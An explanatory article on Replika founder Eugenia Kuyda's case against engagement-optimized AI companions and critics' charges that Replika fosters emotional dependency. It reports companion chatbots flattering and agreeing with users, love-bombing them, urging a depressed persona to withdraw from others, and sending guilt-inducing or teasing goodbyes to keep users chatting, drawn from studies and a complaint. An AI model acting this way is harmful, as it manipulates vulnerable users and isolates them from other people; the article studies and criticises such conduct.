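# Eugenia Kuyda on engagement, emotional dependency and AI companions

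## Who Eugenia Kuyda is and how Replika works

Eugenia Kuyda is a Russian-born entrepreneur and former journalist who founded Replika, one of the first AI companion apps, and led it until 2025. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance, rather than for tasks. Kuyda argues that companions that hold attention for its own sake could leave people lonelier, and that companies should build them to help people flourish instead. Critics argue that Replika's own design encourages emotional dependency, an attachment that harms users or displaces their relationships with other people.

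A companion chatbot differs from an ordinary assistant mostly in what carries over from one conversation to the next. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, writes that an assistant's session closes once it answers the question, while a companion has a persistent character and an ongoing relationship with the user. Someone who asks for a recipe has little reason to care which chatbot answers, but a Replika user comes back to the same named character, with a face, a voice and a stored record of earlier chats.

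### What a Replika user does

According to Replika's guide, a new user enters a first name, an email address and pronouns, then picks a gender and a 3D avatar for the companion. On a phone, the user can also adjust the avatar's hairstyle, skin tone and eye color. The user then names the companion and collects a first "daily login reward", and the chat opens. *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists clothes, hobbies and personality traits as choices. In January 2025, eSafety noted that the character's mood varied with what the user wrote, how often the user wrote, and how many in-app gifts the user gave.

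Users choose their relationship with the companion in its profile. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor, and every option except friend needs a paid subscription. The choice sets the tone of the replies. If a user picks "mentor", for instance, Replika responds as if the user is working on goals and wants encouragement.

After that the user talks to the companion by text, voice or video. According to Replika's fact sheet, Luka, the company that owns and operates the app, rebuilt it in 2026 with more lifelike avatars, real-time video calls and a new memory system. Replika can also start conversations. Its App Store listing advertises "proactive check-ins", and users can connect other apps, which Luka hopes will help Replika message them at the right moments. In a review on the same listing, one otherwise delighted subscriber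 complains that his companion forgets things they have just discussed and keeps offering him breakfast at four in the afternoon.

The replies come from a language model, a neural network that produces text from patterns learned in training. Luka can change the model while the companion's name and face stay the same, and users notice when it does. Kuyda discussed this in August 2025 on TBPN, a technology talk show. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), Luka was still running a model from 2020 for people who refused to move to a newer one.

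### From a memorial chatbot to a companion

Kuyda's company, Luka, started building chatbot technology in 2013 and had trouble finding a use for it that consumers wanted. Its early product was a concierge that took requests by chat. Then, on November 28, 2015, a car struck and killed her close friend Roman Mazurenko in Moscow. Kuyda reread the thousands of messages they had exchanged and asked his friends and relatives for theirs. Sisto relates in *Chatting With the Dead* that Kuyda set aside the messages that were too personal and, with help from computer scientists she knew, turned the rest into a chatbot that wrote like Mazurenko. The team fed the messages into a neural network from Google, using Luka's existing chatbot structure.

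People who had known Mazurenko found the imitation close. His mother felt she was getting to know her son better, and also described the effect as "the illusion that he's here now", according to a story by the technology journalist Casey Newton excerpted in Longreads (2016).

Luka then put the bot into its public app, where strangers could talk to it too. Quartz (2017) reported that the response surprised the team. People emailed to ask for bots of themselves or of someone they had lost, and Kuyda decided she no longer wanted to make "a weather bot or a restaurant recommendation bot". Luka released Replika on Apple's App Store on March 13, 2017, and opened it to the general public that November. In Replika's *Press & Research*, the company now calls it the first AI companionship app, while Kuyda says it was "one of the first".

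Replika was originally meant to create a replica of its user. Users spent hours answering questions, and the system used their answers to build a bot that was supposed to write as they would and might one day handle their scheduling. But the questions also had their own appeal. In daily sessions, the app asked users what they had done, what the best part had been, and how they would rate their mood from 1 to 10. The Quartz reporter started in a bad week, rating his days at about 4, and found that his ratings rose gradually as he got used to writing about his day. His was only one experience, but Luka was hearing similar things from people who wrote on its Facebook page that they had few others who would listen.

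Replika's role as a listener outlasted its role as a replica. Kuyda explained the reasoning in 2026, in Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, an interview with Newton. The models of 2016 mostly produced non sequiturs, so Luka could not make a chatbot that talked well. But it could perhaps make one that listened, and that might be enough for many people. She said the product depended less on technical capability than on "human vulnerabilities", by which she meant how badly many people wanted someone to hear them out and accept them. The remark is candid but awkward for her, since people with that need may benefit most from an accepting chatbot and also find it hardest to leave.

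Replika's emphasis on listening and acceptance also draws on psychotherapy. The American psychologist Carl Rogers held that clients change when the therapist offers unconditional positive regard, which means accepting them warmly whatever they say, feel or do. Luka designed Replika to give positive feedback in this spirit, and the team worked with psychologists on questions that would get people to answer frankly. If a user admits to shouting at his brother, Replika is meant to respond with interest and warmth, without reproach.

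Rogers did not equate acceptance with agreement, since a therapist can accept a client fully and still question the client's plan. He also expected therapists to be genuine and to understand the client's experience from the inside. Replika borrowed the acceptance, which is the easiest part to imitate in text. Luka has marketed the companion as "always on your side", and one long-standing customer complains in an App Store review that his Replika "agrees to all I say". The line between companionship and therapy has also become unclear. Rödder's *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* quotes Kuyda describing Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one", whereas eSafety points to a Luka help page that explains why the app cannot replace therapy.

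### Kuyda's positions and their dates

Kuyda made some of her statements about companions as head of a company that sold one, and others as its former head, with a stake in it still. She was chief executive in July 2023, when *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reported her forecast about romance with chatbots. She still held the post in June 2024, when she told Fortune (2024) that such relationships could become "stepping stones" to human ones. Her fullest public case for judging companions by flourishing rather than screen time is a TED talk, *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?* (Kuyda, 2025), which was released as a podcast on January 18, 2025, around the end of her time in charge.

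According to Rödder, Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025. Dmytro Klochko succeeded her. NeuronFeed's *What Replika Is*, a thinner source, is consistent with this and mentions regulatory correspondence that listed Klochko as chief executive by May. TBPN Digest's summary of August 7, 2025 mistakenly gives Kuyda the title, probably because the business press did not cover the handover until October. Kuyda was therefore a former chief executive when she spoke on TBPN and when Rödder interviewed her in October 2025. She was still not a disinterested observer, because she remained an adviser to the company and, by her own account, its largest shareholder.

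She now runs Wabi, a platform where people make small apps by describing what they want and share them with others. *Replika founder raises $20M pre-seed for Wabi, the 'YouTube of apps'* (Mehta and Bellan, 2025) reported that she had raised $20 million for it by November 2025. On October 19, 2026, she opened Wabi's AI assistant for group chats to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

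### How many people use Replika

Published figures for Replika's users range from 2 million to more than 42 million, largely because they count different things. A registered user is anyone who ever opened an account, including people who have since deleted the app. An active user has used the app within some recent period, often a month. The highest number comes from the company, and Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, correctly describes it as a count of registrations. Klochko's May statement, Replika's *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026), refers only to "over 40 million" people.

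| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, some months after the App Store release | Over 100,000 | Downloads | Quartz |
| First two months, by Klochko's account | 2 million | People who "showed up" | Replika |
| July 2023 | 2 million, of whom 500,000 paid | Active users, according to the company | Kahn |
| June 2024 | 2 million, of whom 500,000 paid | "Users" | Fortune |
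| October 2025 | Over 30 million | "Users", according to the company | Rödder |
| November 2025 | 35 million | "Users" | Mehta and Bellan |
| June 2026 | More than 42 million | Registered users, according to the company | Ellerton |

Kuyda said in August 2024 that Replika had passed 30 million sign-ups, a running total that includes people who have since left. Fortune had reported 2 million users two months earlier, which suggests that roughly one in fifteen of those who had ever signed up were still using the app. This estimate is rough because Fortune's number is identical to the one from the year before and may repeat it. Neither Klochko's statement nor the company's 2026 fact sheet includes a count of active users, so they don't show how many people have a Replika companion today. Studies that recruit current users will mostly miss people who found the app useless or upsetting, because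 those people are likely to have left.

### Attachment, dependency and engagement optimization

People became attached to much cruder chatbots long before Replika. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that turned users' statements into questions, partly as a parody of Rogers's style of therapy. Users' reactions appalled him. Quartz recounts that people confided in ELIZA and described the experience as meaningful, even some who had watched him write the code.

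Emotional attachment is a bond that a person feels with a companion, and it may be harmless or helpful. A man who lives alone might enjoy telling his Replika about his day each evening and spend Saturday with his friends. He is attached, and there is no obvious problem. Kuyda, speaking to Rödder, compared such attachment to the deep relationships people have with dogs and cats.

Emotional dependency is attachment that continues despite harm, crowds out other relationships or makes losing the companion hard to bear. The same man would be dependent if he began turning down his friends' invitations to stay in the chat, and kept doing it even though he felt worse.

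How strongly a person feels does not settle which of these they have. One App Store reviewer writes of sometimes being so busy that they go whole days without saying hello to their AI friend. When a second chatbot generated a message that this friend had died, the reviewer panicked and felt guilty, believing they had somehow killed it. The reviewer is clearly attached to the AI friend but also has a full life. Even the panic is weak evidence of dependency, since people grieve for a dog without anyone thinking they depended on it. Being unable to sleep or work for weeks after the loss would suggest dependency. A survey that measures only how close users feel to their companions therefore cannot show dependency. It would need questions about harm, other relationships, and what happens when the companion is gone.

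Unlike attachment and dependency, which are conditions of users, engagement optimization is something a company does. It chooses models and features because they increase use, measured in minutes, messages or return visits. A video service does this when it tests two home screens and keeps the one that gets people to watch longer, without finding out whether they were glad they did. The maker of a companion could run the same test on two language models and keep the one whose users send more messages. It could end up with dependent users without intending to, because the message count rises both when people enjoy a conversation and when they cannot stop, and the company cannot tell which from the count alone.

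## Why Kuyda rejects engagement as a goal and what she would put in its place

Kuyda objects to optimizing AI companions for engagement because a companion built to hold attention could replace the people in its user's life. Kahn reported in July 2023 that she called it "really dangerous" for rival companies to keep users on their apps as long as possible. She made the case most fully in her 2024 TED talk, which Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship* quotes at length. In the talk, she called AI companions "potentially the most dangerous tech that humans ever created", but also said they could rescue people from loneliness. She argued that the outcome depends on what companies build companions to maximize.

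### How engagement could make people lonelier

Kuyda's argument starts with the appeal of AI companions, which answer at any hour and take the user's side, while friends go to sleep, lose patience and have problems of their own. In *Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said it was natural to fall in love with something that is always there, never criticizes you and accepts you as you are. In her TED talk, she describes future companions that understand their users and adapt to them better than any person could.

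If a company keeps whichever version of its companion people talk to longest, the companion will gradually get good at whatever prolongs a conversation. That might be humor or real understanding, but it might also be flattery or a sad message whenever the user tries to leave.

According to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), Luka deliberately programmed early Replika models to "love-bomb" users with affection to make up for how limited the models were. One user told his Replika that he was thinking of killing the Queen, and it went along with him. Police later caught him at Windsor Castle. Kuyda concluded that agreeing with everything a user says is unsafe, however kind the intention. The case shows how badly constant agreement can go when a user needs someone to object. It doesn't show that engagement tests produce flattery, because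 Luka chose love-bombing by hand.

Companions take up time that users could spend with friends, but Kuyda worries even more that perfect companions will leave people with "no willpower to interact with each other". Human friends take effort, because they have to be visited, forgiven and listened to in turn, and someone used to a companion that needs none of this may stop making the effort. The user ends up lonelier and has more reason to go back to the companion.

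The first half of this argument is fairly secure, since it mostly describes what happens when a company selects for how much people use its product. The second half is a prediction about people and could be wrong. For example, someone might talk to a companion during hours they would otherwise have spent watching television alone.

Kuyda also compares AI companions to human relationships. "Relationships that keep us addicted are almost always unhealthy," she said in the TED talk. But new parents think about their baby all day, and new couples about each other, and this is not usually unhealthy. She put the point more carefully in Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, a podcast interview from about the same period, where she described a preoccupation that is also "affecting your life and your other relationships". By that account, long hours with a companion are a warning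 sign, and the harm is to the rest of the user's life.

Kuyda's main precedent is social media. She said people were so excited about what it could do for them that they gave little thought to what it might do to them, a contrast she credits to the researcher Sherry Turkle. In 2020 she was more tentative, telling Fridman that the most connected generation also seemed to be the loneliest and that social media made her feel lonelier, but that she didn't know exactly what the measurements showed. By May 2025 she was blaming smartphones and social media outright. Loneliness and phone use could rise together for other reasons, so the comparison works better as a warning about incentives than as evidence of what companions do to people.

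Kuyda thinks it is too late for people to give up their devices, and admits that she can't stop scrolling herself. Instead, she wants a technology powerful enough to pull people back towards each other. The companion she imagined in the TED talk notices its user on Twitter first thing in the morning and nudges them to go outside. It also suggests contacting a neglected friend, or helps settle an argument with a partner. In another example, it tells the user to "get off the app and call your friend Travis". She has also suggested that companions could help users find compatible people to meet.

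A companion can recommend calling Travis only if it has information about who Travis is and how recently he and the user have spoken. Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that she would like Replika to have access to a user's emails and location. The companion she proposes would therefore have at least as much information and influence as the version she fears, which is why its goal matters so much to her.

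### Children and advertising

For now, Kuyda opposes AI companions for children. She argued in the TED talk that children and teenagers have plenty of chances to make friends at school and college, yet some already spend hours a day talking to AI characters. She expects good companions for children to be possible one day, but she thinks companies should first show that they can do a good job with adults, because nobody yet knows how today's companions affect young people.

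The uncertainty is a better reason to admit only adults than teenagers' chances to make friends, because some teenagers have nobody to talk to even in a crowded school. Kuyda was a lonely teenager herself. She told Fridman that when she builds AI friends, she thinks of herself at 17, writing "horrible poetry" at home with a dial-up modem. At that age, she would have been too young to use Replika.

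Kuyda developed her case against advertising over several interviews. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO* (early 2024), she described a bad companion business as one that gets people "hooked and attached in a bad way" and then shows them "a lot of ads". Advertisers pay for attention, so each extra minute of conversation earns the company money. A companion could also use its users' trust to sell things. A user who tells it every night how lonely he feels may well trust its opinion about a dating service, or even an election. On Pioneers of AI, Kuyda objected to companions that make people buy things or vote for someone, because the company is then using people for its own ends.

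Kuyda wants the user "to pay and not be the product". Replika charges subscriptions, though critics dispute how far this removes the incentive to keep people attached. She would eventually like to rely on donations, with each user paying according to how much the companion had helped. That would tie the company's income to a benefit users can feel, but someone who can't bear to lose a companion might also rate its help highly.

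By August 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Kuyda wanted advertising banned as a business model for companions. It is unclear whether she meant a law or a voluntary rule for companies. A voluntary rule would fit her earlier views better, since she had told Pioneers of AI that governments could hardly regulate such a fast-moving field. She preferred that each company tell people, when they download a companion, what its goal is and how it makes money.

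### From happiness to flourishing

The goal Kuyda would put in place of engagement has changed over the years. In 2020 she wanted to make people feel better and less lonely. In early 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she said the guiding measure should be "some sort of human happiness". By the time of the TED talk, the goal was flourishing, "a state in which all aspects of life are good". She listed meaning and purpose, close social connections, happiness, life satisfaction, and mental and physical health. On Pioneers of AI she added financial stability.

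Kuyda moved on from happiness as a goal because she thought it was too narrow. Someone whose friend has just died is unhappy, she pointed out, but may still be flourishing. A companion aiming only at happiness might try to distract that person from grief, while one aiming at flourishing could help them mourn.

Her list draws on academic research and closely resembles one that Tyler VanderWeele, a Harvard epidemiologist, published in 2017. In lecture slides, Horvitz (2022) gives VanderWeele's five areas as happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. Kuyda leaves out character and virtue, which matters for a product whose main skill is sympathy. A man who bullies his junior colleagues may be healthy, satisfied with his life and close to his family, and a companion that followed Kuyda's list would have little reason to bring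 up the bullying.

Flourishing can sometimes mean seeing fewer people. Kuyda thinks a companion should sometimes challenge its user, and might even advise them to drop a friend who is bad for them. This could help someone leave an abusive relationship, as she says Replika has done. But the companion usually has only the user's account, and if it also tends to agree with them, it could talk them out of a good friendship after one bad week.

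She also judges romance with a chatbot by whether it makes the person happier in the long run. She applied this test to marriage in an August 2024 interview with Nilay Patel, host of the podcast *Decoder*. Dixit (2024), in *Can you marry your AI companion?*, reported from the same interview that Kuyda wanted Replika to complement human relationships, not replace them.

These two positions can conflict. A man might be content with his chatbot wife for ten years and see nobody else. He would pass the happiness test, even though Replika had replaced other people in his life. In 2023 Kuyda doubted that someone with only a virtual friend would be happy, because happiness is associated with having real friendships. That may be true of most people, but it doesn't resolve this man's case. The flourishing goal would count his isolation against the relationship, unless the chatbot qualifies as a close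 social connection, which Kuyda's definition leaves open.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has two versions of an AI companion and assigns lonely users to them at random. When a user writes that they feel alone, version A replies with a warm question, and the conversation runs for 20 minutes. Version B sympathizes and suggests phoning a friend, and the user leaves after 3 minutes. The company records how long each conversation lasts, asks the user to rate it straight away, and measures wellbeing a month later. Both groups start with an average wellbeing of 5.5 out of 10. All the numbers are invented.

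| Measure | Version A: keeps chatting | Version B: suggests phoning a friend | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app that evening | 20 | 3 | A |
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | A |
| Wellbeing a month later, out of 10 | 5.2 | 6.1 | B |

A company that judged the versions by minutes would keep version A. So would one that judged them by ratings, because a sympathetic chat is pleasant and phoning someone can be daunting. Version B does better only on the last measure, because its users have spent the month getting back in touch with people.

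The results could also go the other way. If version B's users had nobody to phone, or their friends didn't pick up, they might feel worse that night and a month later. For someone who is housebound, 20 minutes with a companion may be the best part of the day. The example shows that a company can't find out which version helps people by counting minutes or collecting ratings, not that short conversations are better.

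### What Replika measured

In 2024 Kuyda described several signals that Luka used to improve Replika. Users could ask for a different reply and vote messages up or down. Luka also collected ratings after conversations and ran A/B tests that gave different models to different groups of new users. It tested on new users because, as Kuyda told TBPN, changing the model upsets people who are already attached.

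These are proxy measures, which are easy to record and stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. They have a practical advantage because a vote arrives within seconds and applies to one reply, whereas wellbeing changes slowly and for many reasons. Kuyda said in early 2023 that people who used Replika on a given day sent it 100 messages on average. At that rate, someone would send about 3,000 in a month, and a questionnaire at the end could not show which replies had helped.

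But people vote based on how a reply feels when they read it. If a user has quarrelled with her sister, she may well reroll a reply suggesting that her sister had a point, and give a thumbs-up to one telling her she deserves better. If Luka trains a model on thousands of votes like these, the companion will tend to take the user's side.

Luka has already run into a mild version of this problem. Kuyda explained in 2023 that Replika's replies had become too brief because Luka had trained its models too heavily on feedback from users, who tended to like "shorter, sweeter messages".

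Ratings after a conversation come closer to measuring wellbeing, and Kuyda has relied on them for years. In 2020 she told Fridman that users reported feeling better right after 80% of Replika's conversations. She acknowledged the weakness of this measure, comparing it to feeling better after a bottle of vodka. She said a company also had to check on people a week or two later, or it might miss that they were getting lonelier. She mentioned the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire with 20-question and 3-question versions.

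In early 2024 she said Luka was giving some users questionnaires over time and that the results were improving, but she gave no figures. Replika's main measure was still the share of conversations that made people feel better, which is the kind of short-term signal she had warned about with her vodka example. It also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who comes back for comfort ten times a day counts ten times as much as someone who chats once and then goes out with friends.

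Testing on new users also misses long-term effects. A test that lasts a few weeks can show which model makes a better first impression, but not how a model affects someone who has talked to it every night for three years, when dependency is most likely to appear.

Luka sometimes acted against engagement. Kuyda said she was "not super proud" of the 100 messages a day, and that Luka had built a feature to reduce the number. After 50 messages, the user's Replika got tired and stopped earning points, although the user could keep talking. She said Replika would ideally make someone happier in a minute a day. The feature is evidence that she meant it, though Replikas still earned points for the first 50 messages.

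A better test would randomly assign people to different versions of the app and follow them for months. It would be important to keep following those who quit, since some would have left in disappointment and others because they no longer needed a companion. In KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*, Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, also argues for judging AI by how well it improves people's lives rather than by short-term engagement. *The measurement problem we can't ignore* describes a two-day workshop at the Media Lab where 80 researchers, technologists and advocates tried to design benchmarks for human flourishing with AI, and calls the work "non-trivial".

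Luka does not appear to have published its own measure of flourishing. On May 15, 2026, it released a manifesto for Replika, signed by Klochko, Kuyda's successor as chief executive. "We want to help you flourish in real life," the company writes, mentioning strong relationships, better health and meaning. It presents this as the "single goal" behind its biggest update yet, a companion that knows the people in a user's life and nudges the user to reach out to them.

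This is close to what Kuyda had proposed, but the manifesto contains no questionnaire, target or result. In 2020 she complained that many product makers promised to make people feel less lonely without measuring whether they did. Until Luka publishes a measure, outsiders can't check whether the update helps people flourish, or whether Luka would drop a popular feature that made them lonelier.

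## Critics' claims that Replika's design fosters dependency, and Kuyda's replies

On January 28, 2025, three American advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Luka. The Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode accused the company of deceptive marketing and of designing Replika to make users depend on it. Kuyda, who ran Luka for years, had warned others against such practices.

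### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

Some of the groups' accusations would apply even if nobody had become dependent on Replika. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, they accuse Luka of promising therapeutic benefits without clinical validation, misstating research, and publishing testimonials from customers who don't exist. Some of these testimonials allegedly carried real people's social media handles.

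In the rest of the complaint, the groups argue that Luka makes Replika seem as human as possible, and that this misleads users into unhealthy attachments that can damage their mental health, finances and relationships. In *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, Chow (2025) quotes Sam Hiner, who runs Young People's Alliance, as saying that companies designed these bots "to manipulate people into spending more time online". Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

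There is no public sign that the FTC has acted on these allegations. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still described the 67-page document as a complaint in August 2026. The FTC can investigate privately, so its silence doesn't show that it rejected the case. But a few months before becoming FTC chairman in January 2025, Andrew Ferguson wrote that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He might therefore pursue fake testimonials more readily than emotional dependency.

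In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required companies to answer questions about advertising, safety and data handling. The order went to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI, but not to Luka.

### Humanlike self-presentation

Chow reports that Replika's characters talk about their family, mental health and previous relationships, and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. Luka advertised that users forget they are talking to an AI. Chow also cites a 2023 study in which Replikas sped up relationships by giving presents and bringing up confessions of love. Some users became attached within two weeks.

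A character with an inner life can give people a reason to return that has little to do with what they wanted from the app. Someone who reads that their companion spent a lonely afternoon may open the chat out of concern, as they would call a struggling friend.

Hiner calls the early displays of intimacy "love-bombing". Kuyda has used the same term for Luka's early models, but she disagrees with Hiner about the cause, attributing the behavior to the models' limits.

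Kuyda's main reply is that Replika is open about being software. "It tells you it's an AI," she told Rödder, adding that it has no need to pass for a person. This addresses the charge of deception, at least when the companion is consistent about being an AI, but it is a weaker reply to the charge of dependency, because people can feel obliged to a chatbot even when they know it is software.

In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), participants knew they were talking to an AI companion. When it begged some of them not to leave, just over half of those who wrote back did so politely. When the chatbot asked one participant whether it mattered at all, the participant replied, "You have been more than enough."

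### Expressions of need

A companion can also ask its user for things. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected screenshots that Replika users posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. In one, a user asks whether to leave work early, and Replika recommends leaving so they can spend more time together. In another, the companion asks for a necklace after the user has run out of the app's coins, and the user promises to find a way. Some Replikas expressed jealousy when users mentioned other people.

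Requests like these put the user in the role of caregiver. A man who thinks his companion will be hurt if he goes out for the evening has to overcome guilt to leave, and he may start staying in to avoid feeling guilty.

Zhang and colleagues classed 29.3% of their 35,390 conversation excerpts as harmful, but that total includes insults, violent roleplay and factual errors. The categories closest to dependency are "control", with 639 excerpts (about 1.8% of all excerpts), and "manipulation", with 365 (about 1.0%), which includes attempts to sell things. Users chose what to post, so these percentages don't measure how often Replika behaved this way.

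The overall harm rate may also be too high. Researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts themselves and found harm in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o labeled the rest and evidently classified a larger share as harmful. The screenshots are good evidence that Replikas once made such demands, but the latest are from early 2023, and Luka has changed its models since.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) offer more recent evidence in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They used a language model to play nine people, most with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder. Each persona had a paid Replika account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. After 40 exchanges to get acquainted, the personas took Replika through scenarios chosen for their risk.

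In the scenario most relevant to dependency, personas with depression were withdrawing from other people. GPT-5, which labeled the conversations, classified 46.9% of Replika's replies in that scenario as harmful. One read, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." In a scenario about infidelity, Replika responded, "What if choosing me could lead to something better?" Both lines conflict with Kuyda's 2024 statement to Patel that Replika should complement human relationships.

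The percentages deserve less weight than the replies themselves. The 46.9% is probably 15 replies out of 32. The paper reports a harm rate of 15.2% across all 1,674 replies, but its breakdown by persona works out to about 14.2%. In a check of 250 exchanges, GPT-5's safety labels matched human labels 86.8% of the time. If harm was as rare in those exchanges as in the full set, labeling every reply harmless would have matched the human labels about as often.

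Replika also did better than its rival Character.ai, which had a harm rate of 35.7% with the same personas and scenarios. The researchers attribute most of the harm to agreement with the personas. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the persona had said, while only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. When a persona wanted to withdraw from everyone, supportive replies encouraged the withdrawal.

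Kuyda had responded to earlier criticism of harmful replies in October 2024, telling the Washington Post, in a remark quoted by Chow, that a company can't "account for every single possible thing" people say in a chat and that the technology had improved greatly. This is a reasonable defense of an odd reply but a weaker one of constant agreement, because Luka has marketed Replika as always on the user's side.

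### Messages that discourage leaving

De Freitas and colleagues found that users explicitly said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, none of them from Replika. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, so a company that wanted to keep its most engaged users talking would often know when they were about to leave.

To see how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with an app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. Manipulative replies included those that suggested the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

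| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | No | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0 | 0% |

Replika's result is awkward for Kuyda, who wants companions to send people back to their friends. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can simply let users leave. But it differs from Replika in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

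The audit also provides little evidence about long relationships. The researchers created a new Replika profile for every conversation, so each companion had only four exchanges with its simulated user. A Replika that has talked to someone every night for two years might be more or less clingy. There is also no evidence that Luka intended the replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such behavior comes from developers' instructions, from optimizing the model, or from unplanned effects of training.

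To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4, and send a farewell. Jessie answered some with a friendly goodbye and others with one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

After a friendly goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When Jessie said there was "one more thing" she wanted to say before they went, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain the effect. After each version of the manipulative reply, most people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave.

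Begging worked less well, and people sent only 0.93 more messages when Jessie said she existed solely for them and needed them. In a separate study, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and imagined receiving it from a companion app. The begging made them much more likely to want to quit the app, but the teasing line did not.

This supports the first half of Kuyda's argument against engagement. A company that kept whichever farewell produced the most messages would choose the teasing one, even though people did not enjoy the conversation more. The company might not notice the problem from cancellations either, since the line put few people off.

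But a teasing farewell that keeps someone chatting for an extra minute or so has not made them dependent. Participants had only just met Jessie, and the line worked equally well when the researchers repeated the test after 5 minutes of conversation instead of 15, so it evidently works without any attachment. The experiment did not test whether hearing such lines every night for a year would make a companion harder to give up.

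### Intimacy sold by subscription

Replika offers friendship for free but charges for romance. According to the complaint, as Chow describes it, a Replika sends the user a blurred "romantic" image, and tapping it brings up an offer of the paid version. The groups also allege that Replikas suggest upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments. Encode lists deeper romantic relationships and intimate images among the premium features, and calls Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

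The danger is that users are asked to pay when they are least able to judge the offer. Someone who has just told a companion that she feels unlovable may see a locked picture as a sign of affection, and paying as a way to return that affection. If she later cancelled, she would lose a partner as well as an app.

There is little evidence that this creates dependency. The sales prompts are alleged, though Zhang and colleagues found older screenshots in which Replikas encouraged users to buy outfits and upgrade the relationship. Neither source shows whether people who paid became more dependent, or whether people already attached were more willing to pay.

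Rödder suggested to Kuyda that charging for intimacy might tie users more closely to the app. "Yes, like with any big product," she replied. "If it helps you feel better – why not?" By her own vodka comparison, though, feeling better after a chat proves little. She also said only a small number of people used Replika for romance, but gave no figure.

Subscriptions remove the incentive Kuyda dislikes most in advertising. A subscriber who chats for five minutes a day pays the same as one who chats for five hours, and the heavier user costs Luka more to serve. But Luka still gains when people stay subscribed. If a hypothetical subscription cost $10 a month and 10% of subscribers canceled each month, the average subscriber would stay for ten months and pay $100. Halving the cancellation rate would raise that to $200.

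Luka could keep subscribers by making Replika more useful or by making it harder to leave, and its accounts would look the same either way. If a woman cancelled because she had made friends, the accounts would show a loss, though by Kuyda's standard she would be the app's greatest success.

Replika prices some extras by the number of messages they cover. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, describes one that shows the companion's "thoughts" and costs $1 for 50 messages. Another, which is supposed to help Replika respond better to the user's emotions, costs $1 for 100 messages. Users who buy these again whenever they run out pay more the more they chat.

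The farewell audit also suggests that removing advertising may not be enough. Replika carried no ads, yet it produced more than twice as many manipulative goodbyes as Chai, which had ads. Six apps are too few to show what effect advertising has, but the audit does show that an app without ads can still discourage people from leaving.

### Kuyda on responsibility and regulation

Kuyda accepts that companies are responsible for what companions do to people. In the interview published in February 2026, Rödder suggested that Kuyda was leaving too much to users, and Kuyda replied that responsibility lay with "the founders of these companion apps". When Rödder asked how she would make users aware of the dangers, Kuyda pointed to research and media coverage, which leaves much of the warning to people outside the companies. She added that some people will always use technology in extreme ways.

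When asked whether a suicide like those that families have linked to Character.AI and ChatGPT could happen with Replika, Kuyda said Luka couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't, though she knew of no such case.

Kuyda doesn't want lawmakers to set the rules. "I think this should come from inside the industry," she said. She expects companies to develop standards with researchers as they gain experience. "What can regulation really do? It can ban things." Companies know their products better than legislators do, and they can change a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. But Kuyda has also warned that rivals are trying to keep people on their apps as long as possible. Those companies have the least reason to adopt a voluntary standard, and would gain users if more careful competitors adopted one.

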